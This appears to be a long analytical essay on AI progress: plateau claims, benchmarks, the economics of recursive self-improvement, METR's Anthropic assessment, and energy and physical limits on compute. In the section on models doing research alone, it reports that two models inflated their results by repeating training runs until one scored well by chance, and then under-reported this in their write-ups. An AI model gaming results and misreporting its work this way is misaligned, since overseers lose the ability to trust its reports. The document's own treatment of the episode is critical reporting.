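Test writers can build some problems from their solutions, which makes the answers reliable. For example, they can multiply two primes and ask for the factors, or build a simulator, as in *CauSim*, and ask questions about it. They can always make the questions harder by using larger primes or adding variables to the simulator. But these tests cover few of the skills people care about, and the difficulty can rise so steeply that even a large improvement in ability barely changes the results. A model that stopped getting better at factoring might have reached the limit of every known method.

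Forecasts can be scored against what actually happens, even when no judge could assess them beforehand. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Nobody can leak the answers in advance, but chance limits how good the average score can get. If every event in a test really has an 80% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.16. Forecasts that stop improving may therefore have reached the limit of what anyone could predict.

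Testing models on unsolved problems also avoids the limits of judges, as long as someone can check a solution. The proofs of 2026 showed progress that ordinary mathematics tests could no longer measure. But unsolved problems are a poor way to tell when a plateau began, because nobody knows in advance how hard they are. A year without a famous proof might mean only that the easier famous problems had already been solved.

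Where no outside check exists, researchers can try to strengthen the judge. One method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and point out flaws in each other's case. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. But these judges lacked only the text, which they could have understood. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks that year. When the judge wasn't missing a text, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer without one.

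Decomposition divides a long piece of work into parts small enough to judge. This helps if the work can be divided that way, but small errors add up. A judge who is right about each step 99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake over 100 steps.

### Two plateaus that people announced

In November 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

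On the ECI, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, about two points above the trend for models without reasoning training. This trend doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, since those models had other training too, but it shows no halt in progress. The reports were right that larger pre-training runs were no longer the fastest way forward. However, AI as a whole was improving faster. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already reached 142.7 by December 2024, and the best scores rose more than twice as fast after reasoning models appeared as they had before.

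The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a leap. In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI might not get much better than this. GPT-5 was only three ECI points above o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The trend since September 2024 would predict a gain of about four points in that time. The actual gain was smaller because o3 had been slightly ahead of the trend, while GPT-5 was almost exactly on it. GPT-5 was 24 points above the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but people had seen that gain in stages because several models had come out in between.

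The best score rose by only 0.3 points between early August and mid-November 2025, which seemed to support the sceptics. Then Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 and, in December, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1, which put the best score back on the trend. The best score stalled again in 2026, when no model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5's 162.5 between 9 June and mid-August, but GPT-6 Astra set a new record in September.

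Claims of acceleration need the same care. Todd describes how Claude Mythos Preview seemed to make six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, but was about on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch's scale. Although two alarms about plateaus were false, the next one may be correct, since a trend can continue for years and then stop.

### Judging the next one

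When scores next level off, the following steps should help to find out why:

1. Find out what has stopped. One company or one training method can stall while others advance, and the best public model may not be the best model in existence.
2. Look at where the scores lie. Results outside the range from 10% to 90% say little about progress. Specialists should recheck the questions that the best models fail, because faulty questions will be common among them.
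3. Give the old and new models fresh, harder tasks, with the same tools, number of attempts and budget. If the new model does clearly better, the old test had run out. If an earlier gain disappears on the fresh tasks, the scores had been rising without a matching rise in ability.
4. Compare measures that fail in different ways, and do it for each field separately. In mathematics, these could be problems with proof checkers and the rate of contradictions. In business or politics, they could be scored forecasts and blind comparisons with professionals.
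5. Wait long enough. Three months with almost no gain is normal, as 2025 and 2026 showed. Six months without a new record would leave the best ECI score seven points below its present trend, while the lower edge of Epoch's 90% prediction range is only three or four points below it. Epoch fits the trend only to models that set records, so a halt would appear as a long gap between points, and the line itself would not bend.
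6. Check whether developers had run short of chips or electricity, because models might improve again with more of them.
7. Compare the level with what people can do. If ability stopped near that of the best experts in many fields, despite more computing power and reliable verifiers, that would be strong evidence for a ceiling at human level. If it stopped far above people in mathematics and below them in design, the cause would more likely be something particular to each field, such as how easily a computer can check the work.

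## Estimating whether AI progress can sustain itself

The best ECI scores have kept rising, but AI companies have also kept adding chips and staff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. They ask whether AI could reach self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if these inputs stop growing, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

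Researchers already use models to write code, run experiments and suggest changes to training. When they find a better method, they can train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps them look for the next improvement. Some people call any such feedback "recursive self-improvement", according to a METR note that shares two authors with the paper. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for development that needs no people. People who agree about what is happening inside a company can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

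### Why Good's conclusion doesn't follow

An ultraintelligent machine that could design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be one. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good assumed, but none is more than 22% better than the first.

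Improvements often get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort. Unlike most of these industries, AI makes products that also help with its own research. Whether AI progress can sustain itself depends on which grows faster, the models' ability to find improvements or the difficulty of finding them.

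### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, A. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the computing power, A doubles. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

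Past progress affects new progress directly, because each discovery can make later ones easier or harder. It also has an effect through the models, since better methods produce more capable models, which help with research. If C is the models' capability and dA/dt is the rate of new progress, acceleration sustains itself when:

(elasticity of dA/dt to A) + (elasticity of dA/dt to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

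Suppose a 1% rise in A directly raises the rate of progress by 0.4% and also raises capability by 2%. If each 1% rise in capability adds another 0.2% to the rate of progress, the total elasticity is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. If each 1% rise in capability added 0.4% instead, the total would be 1.2.

The threshold is one because the growth rate is new progress divided by past progress. If A rises by 1% and new progress rises by only 0.8%, the growth rate falls. With a constant total elasticity φ, and time measured in suitable units, the process follows a simple equation:

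dA/dt = A^φ

Starting from A = 1, the solution is eᵗ when φ is 1, and otherwise:

A = (1 + (1 − φ)t)^(1/(1 − φ))

| Time (t) | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

At t = 1 the three cases would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, but by t = 4 the largest is more than 160 times the smallest. Even with φ = 0.8, A grows without limit, although its growth rate falls. Failing the condition therefore wouldn't by itself put a ceiling on AI.

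The equation makes A infinite at t = 5 only because it holds φ at 1.2 however large A becomes, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If t is in years, A doubles in about seven weeks at t = 4, and ten doublings later it doubles in under two weeks. No real process could continue this way, because at some point A would have to double in less time than researchers need to run an experiment.

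Particular methods can also be improved only so far. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can improve only twofold. Progress on one part of a process can also leave another part as the bottleneck. Suppose training has two necessary stages of 50 hours each, and AI makes one of them 100 times faster. Training still takes 50.5 hours, so it is less than twice as fast overall. Acceleration could therefore sustain itself for a while and then stop. The gain might still be large, since a process with φ = 1.2 that stopped at t = 4 would already have multiplied A by 3,125.

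### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimated the effect of efficiency on capability from the historical relationship between computing power and ECI scores. By that relationship, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, so one point takes a gain of roughly 15%.

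The remaining number is how much one more ECI point raises research effort, meaning the combined contribution of people, models and experiments. If a 15% gain in efficiency raises research effort by more than 15%, effort grows faster than discoveries get harder to find. The threshold is therefore about 15% per ECI point.

The estimate of the actual effect, about 9% more productivity per ECI point, comes from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. Gains of 15% per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold.

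Nobody has measured the fourfold gain directly, and the estimate is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a fourfold speed-up across all of the employees' work is very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster engineers may still have to wait for experiments, so research as a whole speeds up less than their own work does.

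An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If each of the first eight points raised productivity by 3% and each of the last eight raised it by 15%, productivity would still have almost quadrupled, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. The METR note cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may also be growing faster than the note assumed, which would raise the threshold because each unit of effort would produce less progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that went to running coding models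 had grown 100-fold in six months. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose", and it supports only the conclusion that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over the period it covers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also had a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff work at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

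METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
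| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. It began before the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI found brought both a one-off jump in performance and faster progress. People could have invented reasoning models without much help from AI, so some of the gap between the two periods may not be due to the loop.

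Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed this material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on both that finding and the 80% figure.

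Even if both figures are right, a doubled pace isn't the same as self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, progress would jump at first. But researchers would also use up the easy discoveries sooner, and the pace would gradually fall back to what growth in the other inputs could support. Each new model would have to speed up research further to maintain the faster pace.

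Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must already be much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If the two contributed equally and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour, and if those matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra suggests around ten, to allow for the easy discoveries that faster progress has already used up.

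Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But this is a self-report, and self-reports were also the weak point in the 9% estimate. If the true speed-up were only two or three times, Cotra's reasoning would imply that METR had overestimated either the acceleration or AI's share of it. Cotra adds that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the elasticity condition, and a single doubling isn't enough evidence to tell whether that condition holds.

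METR's estimate also covers only tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which models get rapidly better at the skills that AI research needs but not at most other work. This acceleration could sustain itself without models meeting Good's standard of surpassing people in every intellectual activity.

### Models that do the research alone

Anthropic's researchers work with models, so their speed doesn't show what models could do alone. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

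*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Each had to do the whole project, from forming ideas to analysing results.

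GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. When Epoch compared the methods over similar training times, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one.

Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that relied on such agents would have to pay people to recheck everything, which would reduce the speed-up.

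The models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the paper's method, while Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

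This was a single hard task. Published methods are the ones that worked, so most human teams with the same budget would probably also fail to match one. The result is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably replace researchers, but little evidence of how much they speed researchers up, so it is compatible with METR's doubling.

### Diminishing returns and scarce computing power

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.7 times. Much of this gap could come from how much one trusts the reported fourfold gain in productivity. On their scale, Naam's range would mean that each ECI point now adds 1.5% to 3% to productivity, for a total gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points. That is close to the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported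 in METR's survey.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects models to help build their successors, but he also expects friction to use up part of the gain each time. If so, the total elasticity would fall as models improved, even if it was briefly above one. The example of the two training stages shows how this could happen. The elasticity could also rise, because a model that automates the last stage still done by people could remove a bottleneck that had held back all the others.

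Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a software-driven intelligence explosion is plausible. Past discoveries in software have not, by themselves, made later ones easy enough to sustain acceleration. But if AI did all the research, any gain in efficiency would also let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Progress would then accelerate if doubling research effort more than doubled efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at 1, which is exactly at that threshold. The estimate of tenfold yearly gains in efficiency would put the return at about 2. On these figures, an explosion is a serious possibility if the extra AI researchers have enough computing power for their experiments.

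They may not. Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Suppose research depends equally on labour and experiments, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while the computing power for experiments stays the same. The result depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments:

| How well labour replaces experiments | Increase in research output |
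|---|---|
| Very well (ordinary average of 100 and 1) | 50 times |
| Moderately (geometric mean) | 10 times |
| Poorly (harmonic mean) | 2 times |

In the last case, even unlimited labour could at most double output. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the September paper, tried in 2025 to find out which case is closest to reality. They used data on how leading companies' spending on staff and computing responded to changes in relative prices. One version of their analysis suggested that labour could replace computing power fairly well, but another, which allowed for the growing size of leading experiments, suggested that it could not. The data therefore couldn't settle whether computing power is the bottleneck.

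Better methods might also raise capability only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless T also rises. Companies can buy more chips with the money that better models earn, which creates a slower feedback loop through the economy, but energy and chip supply limit how far that can go.

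### The measurement that would separate these positions

The most useful number would be the increase in research output from one more ECI point, with the budget for experiments held fixed. Researchers would also need to see whether this increase grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes close. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and each could spend eight hours of their own working time making a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That would reach 15% per ECI point only if the two models were about four points apart, and would be about 6% if they were ten points apart. The pilot used a single short task with easily checked results,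 so the speed-up in ordinary research could be quite different.

A fuller experiment would assign research teams inside a company to an older or a newer model, and to a normal or a doubled budget for experiments. After several months, the company would test whether the teams' discoveries made a large training run more efficient. The positions predict different results:

| Result | Position it would support |
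|---|---|
| A gain of 1.5% to 3% per ECI point | Naam's |
| A gain above 15% that keeps growing with newer models | Eth and Davidson's |
| A gain that shrinks with newer models | Lambert's |
| A large gain only for teams with the doubled budget | That computing power is the bottleneck |

The number of teams needed would depend heavily on which models were compared. If teams' results had a standard deviation of about 50%, detecting a 15% difference between models one point apart would take around 200 teams with each model, more than any company could spare. If the models were five points apart, the same effect per point would double research output, and about eight teams with each would be enough.

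Cunningham and colleagues suggest studying the computing bottleneck more cheaply by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, a large supply of AI researchers would soon run short of computing power. The answers would only be opinions, but from people who decide every week which experiments to run.

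## Calculating the limits set by energy and physics

A shortage of computing power could hold back AI research, so it matters how much can be built. For the rest of this decade, that depends on how fast companies can build data centres, chip factories and power stations. In the longer run, it depends on how much energy anyone can collect and on the minimum energy that physics requires for some steps of a computation. These long-run limits are many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above today's computing power.

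### Power, chips and money

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours, given in the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% that year, and use at centres built for AI grew by 50%. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people now give models much heavier work. An agent's task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text question.

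The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030 and that the AI-focused ones will triple their use. Tripling in five years means growing by about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The agency expects bottlenecks to hold growth back, including slow grid connections, a backlog of gas turbine orders, and a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. The memory shortage should last until at least the end of 2027.

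The largest sites have grown much faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the largest in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, where the computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, by another Epoch AI estimate. Together, these trends imply that each watt does about 40% more computing every year, the same rate that *If Anyone Builds It* gives for improvements in AI hardware.

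This growth can't last long. If the largest site's power kept doubling every ten months, in about nine and a half years it would use as much electricity as the whole world does now. The largest planned project in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, about half of what the trend would give by then. Companies could still start a larger one in time to match the trend, because data centres often take only one to two years to build.

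Chips may become scarce before electricity does. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an analysis by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, notes that AI chips already use about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories. These need lithography machines that only ASML can make, and even at full capacity ASML might allow world chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by roughly 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. A tenfold increase would then take more than five years, instead of about two or less.

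Money seems less likely to run out first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use, under a plan the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. But bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and use, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

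80,000 Hours expects these limits, along with a shortage of researchers, to slow progress sometime between 2028 and 2032 unless AI itself overcomes them. It also expects a training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations (additions or multiplications) to be possible by 2028. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, forecast runs ten times larger by 2030, with electricity as the first constraint. To meet that forecast, training runs would have to triple in size each year from 2028 to 2030, within the period when 80,000 Hours expects a slowdown, though even 50% a year would be fast growth.

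### The least energy needed to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information must release heat, and this sets the limit in principle. A box holding a single gas molecule can store one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up in the left half, wherever it started. A piston can do this by pushing in from the right until the box's volume is halved.

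A single molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work done by the piston is this pressure added up over the whole change in volume:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2, taken from half the volume to the full volume

If the gas stays at the same temperature, all this work leaves the box as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it comes to:

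1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

No device can erase a bit at temperature T while releasing less than kT ln 2 of heat. The bit has two equally likely states before the erasure and only one afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much, which takes kT ln 2 of heat. A colder computer would release less heat per bit, but on Earth the energy needed to run even a perfect refrigerator would cancel the saving.

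One joule can therefore pay for erasing at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this limit to estimate roughly how far AI could grow. It measures this growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

| Source of growth | How Forethought reaches its estimate | Orders of magnitude |
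|---|---|---|
| Chips | From 10¹³ operations per joule to 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 6 |
| Energy on Earth | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power raises the total supply 3,000-fold | about 5 |
| Energy in space | Solar collectors capture everything the Sun emits, a billion times more again | about 9 |
| Software | Training becomes as efficient as human learning (5), then better still (4 to 10) | about 12 |

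These add up to 23 orders of magnitude without energy from space and 32 with it. 80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute has been growing about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it would reach these limits in about 21 and 30 years, respectively.

Forethought's figure for the efficiency of today's chips is somewhat too high. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on the 8-bit numbers that Forethought assumes. Dividing Colossus 2's total 8-bit operations per second by the site's 1,246 megawatts gives about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, a quarter of Forethought's figure. The lower figure leaves slightly more room for improvement.

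The figure for the limit is less well supported. An operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it loses at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for the steps in between, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. But an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has several hundred logic gates, and most of them discard about a bit each. Random heat would also corrupt signals as weak as kT ln 2, so ordinary circuits need signals tens of times stronger. Allowing for both would lower the limit to roughly 10¹⁶ operations per joule, still about 4,000 times better than Colossus 2. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the present type could improve about 200-fold.

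Forethought's starting point, that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, is out of date. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, and 30 gigawatts would be nearly 1% of the world's electricity, so part of the hundredfold increase has already happened.

Raising today's electricity supply 3,000-fold would give about 10¹⁶ watts, or 6% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Panels that convert a fifth of the light would have to cover nearly 30% of the planet, oceans included, even if the air and clouds blocked none of it. The factor for space is physically correct, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, but that doesn't mean anyone could build the collectors. As Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out, people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about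 how difficult such projects would be for it.

Software is the weakest part of the estimate. Forethought guesses that learning over a human lifetime takes about 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ a second for about 30 years. Nobody has measured how many operations a brain performs, and the guess could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Forethought then assumes that a model of the GPT-6 generation would need 10²⁹ operations to train, 100,000 times as many. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could train models with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026. If that is the right comparison, the gap between training a model and human learning is under four orders of magnitude instead of five.

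The remaining four to ten orders of magnitude come from arguments that learning could be far more efficient than in people. For example, humans spend little of their lives on focused study, and brains had to evolve within the limits of biology. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but they don't show that it would be a factor of 10,000, let alone ten billion.

### What a gigawatt could do

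A large site today uses about a gigawatt, or a billion joules a second. On Forethought's figures, that gives:

- 10²² operations a second with today's chips, or a human lifetime's worth of learning (10²⁴) every 100 seconds;
- 3 × 10²⁸ operations a second at the limit, or 30,000 lifetimes' worth every second.

At the limit, the site would perform in about three days as many operations as all eight billion people alive use for learning over their lifetimes. With the corrected figure for today's chips, the site would take about seven minutes, instead of 100 seconds, to match one person's lifetime of learning. But these figures only count operations, and training today's models takes thousands of times more operations than a person seems to need for learning.

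The human brain shows that learning can take far less energy than training a language model does. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it is about 20 times as energy-efficient per operation as Colossus 2. The difference in total energy used for learning is much larger. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years, which an average American household uses in six months. A gigawatt site running for 100 days uses about 450,000 times the brain's total.

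The comparison overstates the brain's advantage in some ways. A trained model covers far more subjects than any person, and developers can copy it as often as they like. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* adds that evolution may have done part of the brain's learning in advance, much as pre-training prepares a model for fine-tuning. The 5 megawatt-hours exclude any energy evolution used for that. Even so, the brain shows that physics allows intelligence that runs on 20 watts.

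A computer might use less energy than the Landauer limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary circuit that adds 3 and 5 outputs 8, and nobody can recover the original numbers from the 8 alone. A reversible circuit would output 8 and 3, from which the 5 follows, so it would erase nothing. When a long calculation ends, a reversible computer copies the answer and runs every step backwards, which returns its memory to its starting state without erasing information. This takes about twice as many steps, and the heat approaches zero only if the machine runs very slowly. Leading AI chips don't work this way, and Forethought doesn't estimate the possible gain.

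### Why ability grows more slowly than computation

A model's ability grows much more slowly than the computation used to train it. By the historical relationship that Cunningham and colleagues used, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score. All 23 orders of magnitude would therefore add about 345 points, a huge improvement equal to some 14 times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the relationship is based on a small part of this range, and nobody knows whether it would hold over the rest, or what a score of 500 would mean.

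Prediction error shows the same diminishing returns, and no amount of computation can push it below the irreducible loss.

Extra computing power helps even less with some problems. Suppose a planner must find the best combination of yes-or-no choices and has no better method than trying every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work, so 10²³ times more computing power would let the planner handle only 76 more choices. A better method can sometimes avoid the search, as Claude's attack on HAWK did when it halved the effective length of the keys. But for many problems, from scheduling to breaking well-designed codes, nobody has found a method whose running time doesn't grow exponentially, and for some there may not be one.

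Chaotic systems limit prediction in the same way. In these systems, a small error δ in the starting measurement grows exponentially, roughly as δe^(λt), where λ depends on the system. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time of:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, every tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same fixed amount.

A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is a simple example. The blogger chaotropy, in *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, tested two ways of forecasting a real one that IBM researchers had filmed. Forecasts from equations fitted to the recordings stayed within a tenth of the arm's length of the real pendulum for a median of 0.91 seconds, compared with 0.50 seconds for forecasts from a small neural network.

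To find out how much a better forecaster could gain, chaotropy ran the equations from two starting points that the camera could not have told apart. The two runs separated after 1.40 seconds, so a perfect understanding of the pendulum would have added only about half a second to the forecast. A camera ten times as precise would extend the limit to about 2.5 seconds, and one a hundred times as precise to about 3.5. At that rate, predicting the pendulum's motion for a minute would take a measurement more than 10⁵⁰ times as precise, which no instrument could make.

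*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that unpredictability and limits on chips, data and experiments will probably make AI level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who knows everything people know. But the limits on prediction apply to people too, and people are far from them in most fields. Weather forecasters, for example, have extended their useful range by about a day per decade through better measurements and more computing.

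An intelligent system can also often manage without long forecasts. As chaotropy describes, a dragonfly catches its prey about 95% of the time by correcting its course within 30 to 70 milliseconds when the prey turns. A motor with a good sensor could likewise hold a double pendulum upright, although nobody could predict where the pendulum would swing if left alone.

### Whether reasoning can replace measurement

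The objection that chaotropy considers most important is that a model can only guess beyond its recorded data, and only a new measurement can show whether the guess is right. Silver and Sutton made a similar objection about imitation. Engineers designing the engine for the Saturn V moon rocket ran about 3,200 full-scale tests, some 2,000 of them in a programme to cure a destructive instability in the flame. They judged each new design by firing it. On this view, a faster thinker with the same records would still have had to build and fire engines.

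The objection is right that reasoning can't supply facts the records leave open, but records often contain far more than people have worked out from them. Laboratories spent decades solving protein structures one at a time. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from those structures and predicted the shapes of nearly all 200 million known proteins.

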